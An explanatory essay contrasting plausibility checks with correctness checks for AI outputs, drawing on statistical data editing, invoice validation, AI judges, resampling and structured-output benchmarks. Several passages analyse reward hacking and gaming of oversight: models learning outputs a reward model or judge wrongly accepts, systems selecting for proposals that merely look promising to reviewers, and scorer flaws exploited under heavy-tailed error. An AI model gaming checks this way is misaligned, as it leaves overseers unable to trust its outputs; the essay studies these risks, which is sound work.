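# Plausibility checks and correctness checks for AI outputs

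## What separates a plausible output from a correct one?

A correctness check tests whether an output is right by consulting something that can settle the question: a source document, a run of the program, a proof, an independent recomputation, or the outcome in the world. A plausibility check tests only whether the output could be right, without consulting any of these. Statisticians and accountants have long used both kinds of check, and people now use them to decide whether they can rely on an AI system's output. The checker is the program, model or person that accepts or rejects the output. Plausibility checks usually take less work, because the checker often needs only the output itself.

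Suppose a company uses a language model to extract the fields its accounting system needs from incoming invoices. One invoice comes to 1,325.00 euros before value added tax (VAT) and 1,656.25 euros with VAT at 25 per cent. (The figures come from a specimen invoice published by OpenPeppol, the association behind a European standard for electronic invoicing.) The model returns the correct net amount but swaps two digits in the total, giving 1,665.25.

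The accounting system now checks the total. It is a number, so the type is right, and it has two decimals. The currency code, EUR, is on the official list. The total is above zero and below the 10,000 euros at which the company requires a second signature. It is larger than the net amount, as a total with tax should be, and the difference of 25.7 per cent is under the 30 per cent that the company allows for VAT. Every check passes, but someone then opens the invoice and finds that the total is nine euros too high.

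Nothing was wrong with the checks. Each tests a condition that a right total must usually meet, and meeting the condition doesn't make the total right. With a net amount of 1,325.00, exactly 39,750 different totals pass every rule above, and one of them is on the invoice. (How much a pass is worth also depends on how often the model's wrong totals land among the other 39,749, which a count can't show.)

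*Data Validation* (van der Loo and de Jonge, 2020) defines a validation function as a function from the possible data sets to true or false. At least one data set must pass and at least one must fail, because a rule that every data set passes can't distinguish between them. The function takes only the data set d, so it can be written v(d). A correctness check also needs the source s, the thing that the data are about, so it can be written c(d, s). If the model had returned the same fields from an invoice that really did come to 1,665.25 euros, v(d) would have been the same, so only c(d, s) can distinguish the two invoices.

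### Rules for survey data

Statistical offices used such rules long before anyone applied them to AI. Winkler (2018) recounts in *Cleaning and Using Administrative Lists* that the offices collected data mostly by hand through the 1960s. Enumerators filled in forms and made small corrections on the spot, and reviewers made more. Software then began to take over the corrections, using hundreds and sometimes thousands of if-then-else rules. Statisticians call these rules edits, and the work data editing or data validation.

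In the United Nations' *Statistical Data Editing* (1994), Dania Ferguson of the US Department of Agriculture sorts the edits by how much data they cover. A range check tests a single item, such as whether an age lies between 0 and 120. A consistency check compares items within a questionnaire, such as whether the acres of a farm's fields add up to the acres of the farm. Other edits compare a household with its members, or one questionnaire with all the rest. Another edit flags values that vary too little. The total weight of slaughtered hogs should change from week to week, so a figure that hardly moves suggests that somebody carried last week's number forward.

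A value that breaks some rules is definitely wrong, while a value that breaks others only needs checking. Statisticians call these rules hard and soft edits, and OpenPeppol marks its invoice rules "fatal" or "warning" to make the same distinction. Eurostat's *Ecosystem Condition Accounts*, the EU statistical office's rules for environmental data that countries report in 2026, has both kinds. A percentage outside 0 to 100 is an error that the country must correct. A concentration of fine dust in city air outside 5 to 30 micrograms per cubic metre triggers a warning, and the country may keep the figure if it can explain it.

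Morente-Oria (2025), in *Definitions*, a page on a European Commission site for statisticians, says that validation assesses plausibility, so a pass does not guarantee correct data, whereas a failure guarantees incorrect data. The invoice example illustrates the first claim. The second is too strong. It can't apply to soft edits, which by Morente-Oria's own account pick out values that are merely suspicious, and it applies to hard edits only if the rule itself is right. The field's stock example is the married child. Ivan Fellegi and David Holt, whose 1976 article the United Nations volume reprints, give the rule that anyone under 15 should be single, while Winkler uses 16. A record of a married fifteen-year-old therefore passes the first rule and fails the second, whether or not the record is correct.

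Outside statistics, the same idea is called a sanity check, a quick test of whether a result can possibly be true. Someone who multiplies 412 by 38 and gets 1,565 can see the mistake at once, because 400 times 40 is 16,000. An answer of 15,565 would pass the same check but is also wrong, since the product is 15,656.

Keepers of medical records distinguish plausibility from correctness. The review *Electronic Health Record Data Quality and Performance Assessments* lists plausibility (for example, a date of birth must precede a date of treatment) and correctness as separate qualities of a record. *A Comparison of Data Quality Assessment Checks in Six Data Sharing Networks* inventories 11,026 checks from six organisations. Of the checks that could be classified, 49.6 per cent tested whether values were plausible without regard to their order in time.

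Fellegi and Holt list five options for an office when a record fails its edits: check the original questionnaire, contact the respondent again, have a clerk change the record by rule until it passes, have a computer do the same, or drop the record. They recommend the first two wherever feasible, because an office should avoid "manufacturing" data instead of collecting it. Offices often lack the time or money for this, and most of their article is about how to manufacture data well, by changing as few fields as possible and drawing the new values from similar records. But a record of a married twelve-year-old will pass every edit whether the computer changes the age or the marital status, and the office still won't know which change is true.

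Cook, in *Automation and Validation*, describes AI results as "plausible by construction, though not always correct", and calls consistency checks necessary but not sufficient. A language model learns to produce likely text, so its mistakes tend to look likely too, which makes them harder to catch with a plausibility check than random typing errors.

Passing a check becomes weaker evidence of correctness when whoever produces the output learns what the checker accepts. FAO's *Data editing and validation of input data* (2019), a standard of the UN's food and agriculture agency, warns designers of electronic questionnaires against too many hard checks because frustrated respondents learn to get around them and may enter values that pass, whether accurate or not. In AI, the corresponding danger comes from optimisation pressure, meaning training or selection that favours whatever a checker accepts.

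### Correct by which specification?

An output is correct relative to a specification, which is the statement of what a right output must be. So far we have chosen to treat the invoice as the truth, so the specification was that the total should match the one printed on it. This is still ambiguous. OpenPeppol has separate fields for the total with tax and the amount payable, which differ when the buyer has already paid something. If the company had paid 500 euros in advance, the total with tax would still be 1,656.25 euros, but the amount payable would be 1,156.25 euros. A model told to "return the total" that answers 1,656.25 would be right about the first field and wrong about the second, and the instruction doesn't make clear which one the company wanted.

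A precise specification can also be a bad one. While working for Amazon's drone programme, Cook looked into collision-avoidance software, some of which came with a formal proof of correctness, the strictest kind of check. The proof covered two objects flying at exactly constant velocity and the same altitude, but Cook remarks that nobody would need collision avoidance if everything flew like that. The software met its specification but was of doubtful use in the air. Cook thinks someone with a machine-checked proof is far more likely to have proved the wrong thing than to have run into a bug in the proof checker.

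Sets of rules go wrong in a similar way, because together they form a specification that nobody wrote as a whole. Van der Loo and de Jonge give the example of two rules, one requiring a man's income to exceed 2,000 and the other requiring it to be below 1,000. Each rule can be satisfied on its own, but together they reject every man in the data. Software tests are also partial specifications, which is why researchers in automatic program repair call a fix that passes the available tests a "plausible patch" and reserve "correct" for fixes that meet a stronger standard.

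### A difference of degree?

One might object that the invoice example was unfair because the company's rules were loose. OpenPeppol has a tighter rule, *BR-CO-15*, classed as fatal, which requires the total with VAT to equal the total without VAT plus the VAT. If the model had also returned the VAT amount, 331.25 euros, the total would have had to be 1,656.25 euros, and the misread total would have failed. The rule reduces the number of acceptable totals from 39,750 to one. Ferguson also recognises that the rest of a questionnaire sometimes determines a missing value completely, as with a missing sum at the bottom of a column. If a tight enough consistency rule can settle the answer, plausibility and correctness seem to differ only in degree.

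Checking that the net amount and VAT add up to the total confirms the total only if both of those figures are correct. Suppose the model misreads the net amount as 1,352.00, then calculates VAT of 338.00 and a total of 1,690.00. All three figures are wrong, but they satisfy the rule. The company can add rules that tie the net amount to the invoice lines, and each line to a quantity and a price, but a misread quantity would still produce wrong figures that satisfy the rules, because the model has to read some numbers from the invoice. If someone has compared the net amount and the VAT with the invoice, adding them up is an independent recomputation of the total, and therefore a correctness check by the definition given at the start. If nobody has, the sum only shows that the model's figures agree with each other.

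So what matters is the evidence that a check consults, and one can arrange checks on a ladder accordingly.

| Check | What the checker consults | Verdict on the total of 1,665.25 |
|---|---|---|
| It parses | The output and the grammar of its format | Pass |
| Its values are allowed | The output and fixed types, code lists and limits | Pass |
| Its fields agree | Other fields of the same output, and arithmetic | Pass under the loose rules; fail under the tight one if the model read net amount and VAT correctly |
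| It fits other records | Earlier invoices from the same supplier | Pass, if the usual bills are of that size |
| It matches the source | The invoice | Fail |
| It matches the world | The order, the contract and the confirmed receipt of the goods | Fail, and so would a faithful copy of an overcharge |

The lower part of the ladder follows van der Loo and de Jonge, who grade rules from level 0 to level 4 by the variety of information they need. In their scheme, every value belongs to an object type, an object, a variable and a time of measurement. A range check needs only one of each, so it is at level 0. A rule that compares values across several object types, objects, variables and times is at level 4. Even a level 4 rule uses only data that the office already holds.

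What counts as correct depends on the specification. If the model's job is to transcribe an invoice, its output is correct when it matches the invoice. If its job is to report what the company owes, the invoice may itself be wrong, so the checker also has to look at the order and at what arrived. A mismatch between these records doesn't always show which one is wrong. *Source Data Verification (SDV) quality in clinical research*, a review of how trials compare their data with original records, separates an error, which departs from the truth, from a discrepancy, in which two values differ and either or both may be wrong.

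Clinical trials also give an idea of how much the choice of source matters. Staff traditionally copied data from the medical record onto a paper form, and others typed the form into a database. Comparing the database with the form checks whether the typing was correct, but doesn't check the copying. In *Quantifying Data Quality for Clinical Trials Using Electronic Data Capture*, Nahm, Pieper and Cunningham (2008) collected published audits. Audits that compared the database with the form found an average of 14 errors per 10,000 fields, while those that went back to the original record found 976. These averages come from different sets of studies, so some of the gap may reflect which trials got which audit. But Nahm and colleagues also had two trials that were audited both ways. Those audits found 0 and 3.7 errors per 10,000 fields against the form, and 8.3 and 15.4 against the original record.

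The ladder does not account for how precisely the checker compares. If the comparison is loose, even evidence from high on the ladder shows only that an output could be right. Eurostat, for example, compares some of the countries' figures with values derived from the EU's Copernicus satellites. It classes this as a plausibility check, although the satellites provide a separate measurement of the land. The classification is reasonable because Eurostat accepts without comment any figure that differs from the satellite value by less than 10 per cent, and counts only gaps of more than 30 per cent as errors.

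### Checkers for AI systems

Four sorts of checking recur in work on AI, and the name of none of them indicates how high on the ladder it reaches.

An evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do. Researchers run the model on a set of tasks and grade its outputs, often by comparing them with a reference, a stored answer they treat as correct.

An AI judge is a language model that grades a model's output. A reference-free judge has no reference to compare the output with, so it must rely on the task, the output and what it learned in training.

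A reward model scores outputs to provide the training signal for another model. The other model can learn to produce incorrect outputs if the reward model gives them high scores.

A monitor examines a model's outputs, written reasoning or internal activity for signs of misbehaviour. It may be able to check a model's claim that it ran a test against the log of commands, but there may be no similar record for checking the model's explanation of why it did something.

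## How much does passing a check prove?

In the invoice example, only one of the 39,750 totals that pass the loose rules is right, but the company can't tell from that count how far to trust a total that passes. It needs three rates: the share of the model's outputs that are right (a), the share of wrong outputs that the checker accepts (the false acceptance rate, f), and the share of right outputs that the checker rejects (the false rejection rate, r).

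Right outputs that the checker accepts make up a(1 − r) of all outputs, and wrong outputs that it accepts make up (1 − a)f. The chance that an accepted output is right is therefore

a(1 − r) / (a(1 − r) + (1 − a)f)

Suppose the model reads 1,000 invoices and gets 800 totals right. A range check accepts all the right totals and stops 30 per cent of the wrong ones, so r is 0 and f is 0.7. It rejects 60 wrong totals and lets 140 through. Of the 940 totals it accepts, 800 are right, or 85 per cent, compared with 80 per cent before the check. If the check stopped 95 per cent of the wrong totals, it would let 10 through, and 800 of the 810 accepted totals, or about 99 per cent, would be right.

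The share of outputs that pass a check can differ from the model's accuracy. If a is the model's accuracy, r the share of correct outputs the check rejects and f the share of wrong outputs it accepts, the pass rate is a(1 − r) + (1 − a)f, which differs from a by (1 − a)f − ar. The range check accepts 94 per cent of the totals, 14 points more than are right, while the stricter check accepts 81 per cent, one point too many. Zhou (2026) derives the same gap for AI judges in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* and notes that it cannot exceed 1 − a. A judge can overstate a weak model's accuracy by far more than a strong model's, because the weak model makes more errors that the judge could accept.

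A small gap doesn't show that the checker is good, because the two kinds of mistake can cancel out. With f at 0.2 and r at 0.05, the checker accepts 40 wrong totals and rejects 40 right ones. Its acceptance rate then equals the model's accuracy of 80 per cent, but 40 of the 800 accepted totals are wrong. The gap can also be negative. Zhou found a gap of about minus four points when a small model judged its own answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The model answered 89 per cent correctly, so it had few wrong answers to accept and many right ones to reject.

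### Odds and bits

The formula is easier to use with odds. Before the check, the odds that an output is right are a to 1 − a, or 4 to 1 in the example. A pass multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, (1 − r)/f, which is how many times more likely the checker is to accept a right output than a wrong one. The base-2 logarithm of this ratio is the evidence in bits, and each bit doubles the odds.

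| Wrong outputs stopped (r = 0) | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Bits | Accuracy after a pass, a = 0.8 | Accuracy after a pass, a = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 80% | 20% |
| 30% | 1.4 | 0.5 | 85% | 26% |
| 95% | 20 | 4.3 | 99% | 83% |
| 99.6% | 250 | 8.0 | 99.9% | 98% |

The evidence a pass provides, measured in bits, is a property of the check, but the accuracy of the accepted outputs also depends on the model. If only one output in a hundred is right, a check that stops 95 per cent of errors and accepts every correct output will still leave about five out of six accepted outputs wrong.

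Zhou's measurements show how little a pass from an AI judge can prove. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answered the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems, in a format that suppressed its written reasoning and so limited its accuracy to 21 per cent. The same model then judged the answers without a reference. It accepted 96 per cent of the right answers and 65 per cent of the wrong ones, which was 72 per cent of all the answers. By the formula, a pass was worth 0.6 bits, barely more than the range check, and only 28 per cent of the accepted answers were right.

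A rejection is also evidence. If r is 0, every rejected output is wrong, which is the case Morente-Oria had in mind when claiming that a failure guarantees incorrect data. But suppose the stricter invoice check also rejects 5 per cent of the right totals. It now rejects 190 wrong totals and 40 right ones, so about one rejection in six is a mistake. The accuracy of the accepted totals hardly changes, with 760 out of 770 right. False rejections mostly make extra work for the company, while false acceptances leave wrong totals in its accounts.

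### The kind of error matters

A check's f depends on the kind of error. One example is casting out nines, an old test for arithmetic done by hand. To use it on 412 times 38, one adds up the digits of each number, repeating until a single digit remains. 412 gives 7, and 38 gives 11 and then 2. Seven times two is 14, which gives 5, so the product should also give 5. The right answer, 15,656, does. The wrong answer 15,565, which passed the rough estimate in the previous section, gives 4, so this check catches it.

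The method works because a number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder when divided by nine. A wrong answer chosen at random has one chance in nine of leaving the right remainder, so f is 1/9 and a pass is worth 3.2 bits. But swapping two digits doesn't change their sum, so 16,556 passes when the right answer is 15,656. For swaps, f is 1 and a pass is worth 0 bits. Casting out nines would also have missed the error on the invoice, because the model had swapped a 5 and a 6.

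The overall f is an average over the errors that occur, so it can't be worked out from the check alone. If seven wrong answers in ten are random and three are digit swaps, casting out nines accepts 38 per cent of the wrong answers, and a pass gives 1.4 bits of evidence instead of the 3.2 it would give if all the errors were random.

Payment card numbers end in a check digit that helps catch typing errors. The check doubles every second digit, starting with the one just left of the check digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all the digits. The issuer chooses the check digit so that the total is a multiple of ten. Mistyping any single digit always produces a total that isn't a multiple of ten, because the doubling step turns the ten possible digits into ten different digits. Swapping two different adjacent digits does too, unless they are 0 and 9. A random string of digits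 passes one time in ten.

A card number's check digit shows only that the digits are consistent with each other, so a customer who correctly types somebody else's number will pass. It offers no protection against fraud either, since anyone can work out the right check digit for an invented number. Its designers meant it to catch accidental slips, and catching typists' errors well doesn't show that it would catch a language model's errors, which are different.

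### Adding more checks

Adding a second check can catch errors that the first one misses. If the checks make their mistakes independently, their likelihood ratios multiply, so their bits of evidence add. Three independent checks that each stop 30 per cent of errors would cut the 200 wrong totals to 140, then 98, then 69.

Two checks are often less independent than they seem. Casting out threes works like casting out nines, and on its own it catches two random errors in three. After casting out nines it catches nothing more, because any number with the right remainder when divided by nine also has the right remainder when divided by three. Casting out elevens is much more useful as a second check. It alternately adds and subtracts the digits, starting from the right, so their positions matter. The numbers 412 and 38 both give 5, and the product of those results, 25, leaves a remainder of 3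 when divided by 11. The correct answer, 15,656, also gives 3, while the swapped answer, 16,556, gives 1 and fails. Using nines and elevens together misses about one random error in 99 and catches every swap of neighbouring digits.

When two checks run in a row, their combined false acceptance rate is the first check's rate multiplied by the second check's rate on the errors the first accepted, rather than on errors in general.

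AI judges tend to accept the same wrong answers, so each extra judge catches fewer errors than it would if their mistakes were independent. Suppose half of all wrong answers look polished and half look rough, and each judge accepts 90 per cent of the polished ones and 10 per cent of the rough ones. A single judge then accepts half the wrong answers. If the judges' mistakes were independent, three judges would all accept 12.5 per cent of the wrong answers, and ten would all accept about 0.1 per cent. But the first judge rejects most of the rough answers, so 90 per cent of the wrong answers that remain are polished, and the second judge accepts 82 per cent of them. As a result, three judges all accept about 37 per cent of the original wrong answers, and ten all accept about 17 per cent.

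Zhou proves the general version. If each judge's chance of accepting a wrong answer never falls as a shared signal of plausibility rises, and the judges are independent apart from that signal, then the chance that all of them accept a wrong answer is at least the product of their separate false acceptance rates. Changing the voting rule won't solve the problem, provided that an extra vote to accept can never turn an acceptance into a rejection. If an answer looks so good that every judge accepts it, every such rule accepts it too.

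Zhou's data support this. Judges from two other model families, Llama and Gemma, graded the same maths answers as Qwen3-4B. Separately, the three judges accepted 65, 48 and 76 per cent of the wrong answers. Independent judges with those rates would all have accepted the same wrong answer 24 per cent of the time, but these three did so 44 per cent of the time. Requiring all three to agree also rejected a quarter of the right answers. By the formula, the share of accepted answers that were right rose from 28 per cent with one judge to 31 per cent with three. Three independent judges would have raised it to 44 per cent. After Zhou trained the answering model on its own judge's verdicts, all three judges accepted 581 of the wrong answers, compared with about 497 expected from independent judges. By then two of the three each accepted more than 90 per cent of wrong answers, so even independent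 judges would have unanimously accepted nearly half of them.

### Trying again until something passes

A model can answer the same question many times, and a checker can discard the answers that fail. If the model is right one time in five, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts is right is 99 per cent. Using this extra computation to improve accuracy still requires someone to pick out the right attempt.

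Suppose the model answers correctly 20 per cent of the time (a = 0.2), and the checker accepts half of the wrong answers (f = 0.5) and never rejects a right one (r = 0). Each draw has a 20 per cent chance of giving a right answer that the checker accepts, a 40 per cent chance of giving a wrong answer that it accepts, and a 40 per cent chance of being rejected, in which case the model draws again with the same odds. An accepted answer is therefore twice as likely to be wrong as right, so the final answer is right one time in three.

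| Draws allowed | Ends with a right answer | Ends with a wrong answer | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 28% | 56% | 16% |
| 5 | 33% | 66% | 1% |
| No limit | 33.3% | 66.7% | 0% |

The ceiling is the accuracy after acceptance given at the start of this section. More draws make it less likely that no answer is accepted, but only a better model or a better checker can raise the ceiling. When f is 0, the ceiling is 100 per cent.

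Many researchers hoped that weak models could match strong ones by trying repeatedly until an answer passed a check. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured the limit of this approach on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks. It used the few tests that come with each task as the check, and much larger test suites to judge whether the programs that passed were correct. Weaker models had a smaller share of correct programs among those that passed. For some models, that share was below the accuracy of a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, so more attempts could not have closed the gap.

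Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models understand the tasks less well and so write fragile programs that happen to pass. They may be right, but the formula predicts part of the pattern without this explanation. If two models had the same f, the one with the lower a would still have more wrong programs among those accepted.

They also found that more draws could lower a model's score. They gave a model one point for a right program, took away between zero and eight points for a wrong one that passed, and gave nothing if no program passed. With a four-point penalty, accepting a program raises the expected score only if its chance of being right is above 80 per cent. At that penalty, the best limit was five draws or fewer for all four of the Llama and Code Llama models they compared. At high enough penalties, it was best not to draw any programs.

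The number of draws matters here because tasks differ in difficulty, even though the odds on any one task never change. If a model is right 90 per cent of the time on 50 easy tasks and 5 per cent of the time on 50 hard ones, and f is again 0.5, the checker accepts about 48 right answers and 26 wrong ones after one draw per task. With unlimited draws, the totals are about 52 and 48. The first draw finishes nearly all the easy tasks, so later draws go mostly to hard ones, where they add about two right answers and more than twenty wrong ones. Stroebl and colleagues saw this split between easy and hard tasks in their data, though the harm grew much more slowly for some models than for others, and they couldn't explain why.

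Developers have since raised models' accuracy far beyond what resampling could have achieved in that experiment, so the measured rates are out of date. The ceiling still applies to any model whose checker accepts some wrong answers. Zhou later found that judges also passed many more answers than were right in code and competition maths. Selecting the best of several attempts was enough to cause this, without any training against the judge.

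### Selecting for appearance

Picking the best of several attempts relies more on the checker than generating attempts until one passes, because it selects the output the checker rates highest. A contributor to an online forum on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, made a well-known worry about this precise by counting. The question was whether people could let AI systems do alignment research and then judge their proposals.

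There are 2^10,000 possible strings of 10,000 bits. Suppose 2^200 of them are proposals that look promising to a human reviewer, and 2^100 of those would work. (These numbers are illustrative guesses.) A system that picks at random among the promising proposals has one chance in 2^100 of picking one that works. Finding one that works takes another 100 bits of selection, and selecting more strongly for proposals that look promising can't supply them, because all the remaining proposals already do.

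The likelihood ratio leads to the same conclusion. If every working proposal looks promising, the reviewer's approval of a random string provides about 9,800 bits of evidence that it works, far more than any check discussed so far. But the odds that the string works started at one in 2^9,900, so after approval they are still only about one in 2^100.

One reply in the discussion was that reviewers can take longer. The other side guessed that 2^250 persuasive proposals would survive a day of study by an expert, 2^200 would survive a month, and 2^150 would survive five years. By these guesses, the reviewer would still be 50 bits short after five years of study.

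A critic objected that the counting method would apply equally to human researchers and imply that most of their persuasive work is worthless. The method also seems to make the reviewer's skill irrelevant unless the reviewer is nearly perfect. The critic agreed that a short review is easier to fool than to satisfy honestly, but expected this to change in a long review with informed opponents looking for flaws, where doing good work might become the easier way to pass.

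The critic is right that the count doesn't show how often approved proposals are good. Like the figure of 39,750 invoice totals, it gives the chance of a right answer only if the system picks at random among those that pass. People who are trying to find the truth don't pick at random. As the original argument acknowledged, they reach only a tiny part of the persuasive proposals, mostly the part that is true, so they start with a much higher *a*. The argument still holds as a warning about systems that aim at approval itself, because their *a* may be very low and the reviewer can't see that from the proposal.

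If a checker gives scores, users can require a higher score. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a forum post named after the rule that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it, analyzes when this helps. It treats the score as the true value plus an independent error. If the error is light-tailed, meaning that very large errors are extremely rare, requiring a very high score is safe. For example, if value and error follow the same bell curve, half of any extra score reflects real value on average. If the error is heavy-tailed, a very high score is more likely to come from a huge error than from great value.

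Suppose, as a rough example, that one output in a thousand exploits a flaw in the scorer that adds an enormous bonus. The chance that the top-scoring output is one of these rises from about 1 per cent with ten outputs to near certainty with 10,000, and such an output wins because of the flaw. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) extends the result to training on human feedback, where developers commonly add a penalty for moving far from the original model. It shows that when the error is heavy-tailed, a model can earn very high reward despite the penalty and still be no more useful than the original.

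## What do format, type and range checks miss?

Companies that feed a language model's output into other software usually check its form first. They write a schema, which lists the fields the output must contain and the values each field may take, and reject any output that doesn't match it. Many schemas describe JSON, a text format that labels each value with the name of its field. A schema could include the earlier rules about an invoice's currency code and the range of its total.

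Developers can also force the model to follow the schema while it writes, a technique called constrained decoding. A model writes in short pieces of text called tokens, and at each step it gives every token a probability of coming next. Before the model starts, a software library turns the schema into a state machine, in effect a table of the tokens allowed at each point. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that this takes one to five seconds for a complex schema, after which the library can reuse the table. At each step, the library sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and scales up the others so that they add up to one. The model then picks from the remaining tokens. After the name of the total field, for example, it can't write "about", because only a number may follow. Unless it reaches a length limit, the model has to produce valid JSON with the right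 fields and types.

Values that pass these checks can still be wrong. Suppose a model filling in an invoice total assigns a probability of 50 per cent to the correct total, 1656.25, 30 per cent to the misreading 1665.25 and 20 per cent to the word "unclear", with each treated as one token. The schema rules out "unclear", the only answer that would have made somebody check the invoice. The probability of the right total then rises to 62.5 per cent and that of the wrong one to 37.5 per cent. Both grow in the same proportion because the library adjusts the probabilities using only the schema and the text so far, not the invoice.

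Verma (2026) notes in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* that JSON Schema, the usual standard, can't express rules that require fields to agree with each other. Software therefore has to check afterwards, for example, that the net amount and the VAT add up to the total.

### Valid records with wrong values

In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) measured how often valid output is also right. They gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, and compared the answers with reference answers written by people and cross-checked by a model. The texts came from Wikipedia passages (5,000 records), scanned pages (209) and meetings (115). The models received the pages and meetings as transcripts, so the test didn't depend on vision or speech recognition. A value scored only if it exactly matched the reference at the same place in the record, and a record that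 broke the schema scored zero on all its values.

| Source | GPT-5.4: fits the schema | GPT-5.4: values right | GPT-5.4: records fully right | Best model: values right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia passages | 99.9% | 82.5% | 48.6% | 83.0% |
| Scanned pages | 92.0% | 54.6% | 10.1% | 67.2% |
| Meetings | 86.9% | 18.0% | under 1% | 23.7% |
| Overall | 99.3% | 79.8% | 46.9% (without meetings) | 80.4% |

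The overall figures mostly reflect the Wikipedia passages, which carry 93 per cent of the weight. Whole records are right less often than single values because one wrong value makes the whole record wrong. If a record has four values and each is independently right 80 per cent of the time, all four are right 41 per cent of the time.

Passing the schema check was almost no evidence that a GPT-5.4 record was fully right. About 53 per cent of the model's records contained an error, but the schema check rejected only 0.7 per cent of all its records. A pass therefore raised the chance that a record was fully right from 46.9 to about 47.2 per cent, which is 0.02 bits of evidence by the formula in the previous section. A pass gave more evidence, about 0.4 bits, for GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model that broke the schema 15.5 per cent of the time. That was still less than the range check on invoices gave.

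Strict scoring accounts for part of the gap. One question asks whether the film directors Hal Ashby and Ciro Ippolito had the same nationality. The passage describes Ashby as American, and a model that answers "United States" gets no credit for that value. The scoring also counts the order of a list, which makes sense for the lines of a receipt but not for a pair of directors. A model that describes both directors correctly but puts Ippolito first is marked wrong on both names and both nationalities.

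Singh and colleagues also report a score that gives partial credit for shared words. It raises GPT-5.4's result from 79.8 to 86.9 per cent overall and from 18 to 37 per cent on meetings, where people phrase things loosely. But it doesn't separate rewording from error either. "United States" and "American" share no words, so the answer still gets no credit. In one meeting, the target market was people aged "15 to 35 years" and a model returned "25 to 35". Under the published formula, that wrong answer gets 57 per cent of the credit.

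So the true share of wrong values is probably lower than the strict score implies, but it's hard to say by how much. Singh and colleagues print only seven examples of mismatches, which is far too few for an estimate. They class four as real errors and three as rewordings. They also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could, and they estimate that about 3 per cent of the Wikipedia references contained errors. Even with these caveats, the schema check would have accepted "25 to 35" from any model.

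A model can copy every value correctly and still get the record wrong. *Right Values, Wrong Places* (2026) tested six open models from the Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and Ministral families, and scored separately whether each value was preserved and whether it was in the right place. Some outputs kept the values but attached them to the wrong records. If a model swaps the totals of two invoices, for example, a search of the source documents would still find both numbers.

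### Restaurant orders

A wrong value matters more when software acts on it. In *When JSON Is Not Enough*, Li (2026) built OrderBench, a set of 300 plain-English restaurant orders for a seven-item menu. A model had to turn each order into a JSON object and decide whether to accept the order, ask a question or refuse for safety. Four open models handled every order twice, once with the schema only in the prompt and once with the provider also enforcing it, for a total of 2,400 calls.

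Li counted an output as right only if the decision, the items and the customer's stated allergies and diet all matched the answer key exactly. An unsafe acceptance is an accepted order that the restaurant shouldn't carry out because it conflicts with an allergy or diet, or asks for something that isn't on the menu.

| Model | Valid: prompt only / enforced | Right: prompt only / enforced | Unsafe acceptance: prompt only / enforced |
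|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100% / 100% | 83.0% / 81.3% | 0.3% / 0.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100% / 100% | 31.3% / 30.7% | 15.0% / 14.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.7% / 100% | 31.7% / 36.0% | 13.3% / 8.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91.7% / 100% | 0.0% / 2.0% | 45.0% / 41.7% |

With enforcement, all four models produce valid output 100 per cent of the time, but one gets four in five orders right and another gets only one in fifty. Gemma's results were slightly worse without enforcement, so enforcement did not cause its poor performance.

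One customer asked for "Two vegan bowls, only one with avocado." The correct output has two lines, one for a bowl with avocado and one for a bowl without. Qwen3-30B, with the schema enforced, returned a single line with a quantity of two and avocado added. The quantity is a whole number in the allowed range, and the kitchen can make two vegan bowls with avocado, so the mistake can be found only by comparing the output with the customer's request.

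Another customer said "No dairy for me, add cheese sauce to fries." Qwen3-30B should have refused, but it accepted the fries with the sauce. If the object records the dairy allergy, software can compare it with the menu's list of allergens and stop the order. Li recommends such a check before anything reaches the kitchen. But if the model left the allergy out of the object, the check would not detect the conflict. Across the four models, 4.7 per cent of the enforced outputs failed to preserve the customer's allergens correctly.

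The strongest model's failures look milder than you would expect from its score. With enforcement, it made the right decision 98.7 per cent of the time and never accepted an unsafe order. Most of its mistakes were therefore in the details, and Li counts even a missing default size as a failure. OrderBench is also synthetic, with a tiny menu and a single prompt, so its rates are weak evidence about real restaurants.

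### What the checks reject

Format checks stop some bad outputs, and many models produce plenty of them. In *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows*, Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues (2026) ran one model through six Python set-ups on five business tasks, for a total of 5,400 runs. Only 68.4 per cent of the outputs fitted the schema. Much of the variation came from the choice of software. In three set-ups, almost all the output was valid and the average quality score was between 0.91 and 0.94, while the other three did much worse. That gap between validity and correctness is smaller than the one Singh and colleagues found, though the tasks and scoring differ. Valid outputs still lost marks, most often when the model had to extract data or answer questions about a policy.

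Removing invalid outputs doesn't necessarily increase the number of correct ones. *LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) tested 22 open models and GPT-4o on extracting details as JSON from 995 emails, such as sick notes and requests to borrow equipment. In one condition the prompt contained the schema and an example, and in another the software also enforced the schema.

| Total across models | Schema in the prompt | Schema also enforced |
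|---|---|---|
| Failed outputs | 1,597 | 18 |
| Missing fields or values | 2,879 | 1,169 |
| Wrong values or extra fields | 14,171 | 20,652 |
| Outputs entirely right | 7,791 | 7,646 |

Enforcement almost eliminated failed outputs, but slightly fewer outputs were entirely right. Some extra wrong values were inevitable, because a failed output has no values to count. There were 1,579 fewer failures and 6,481 more mistakes, or about four mistakes for each output that no longer failed. Since the emails typically required five to nine values, those outputs could in principle explain the whole increase. But they don't explain why GPT-4o made mistakes in 555 emails with enforcement, up from 473 with the prompt alone.

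A format check can also reject output that is faithful to its source. Verma asked nine OpenAI and Anthropic models for JSON, providing the schema only in the prompt. One schema required identifiers to begin with a letter. A GPT-5.6 model returned "888_7th_avenue" for an entity whose name was a street address, which failed because it starts with a digit. The identifier "building_888_7th_avenue" would have passed, but the task included no instruction to add "building".

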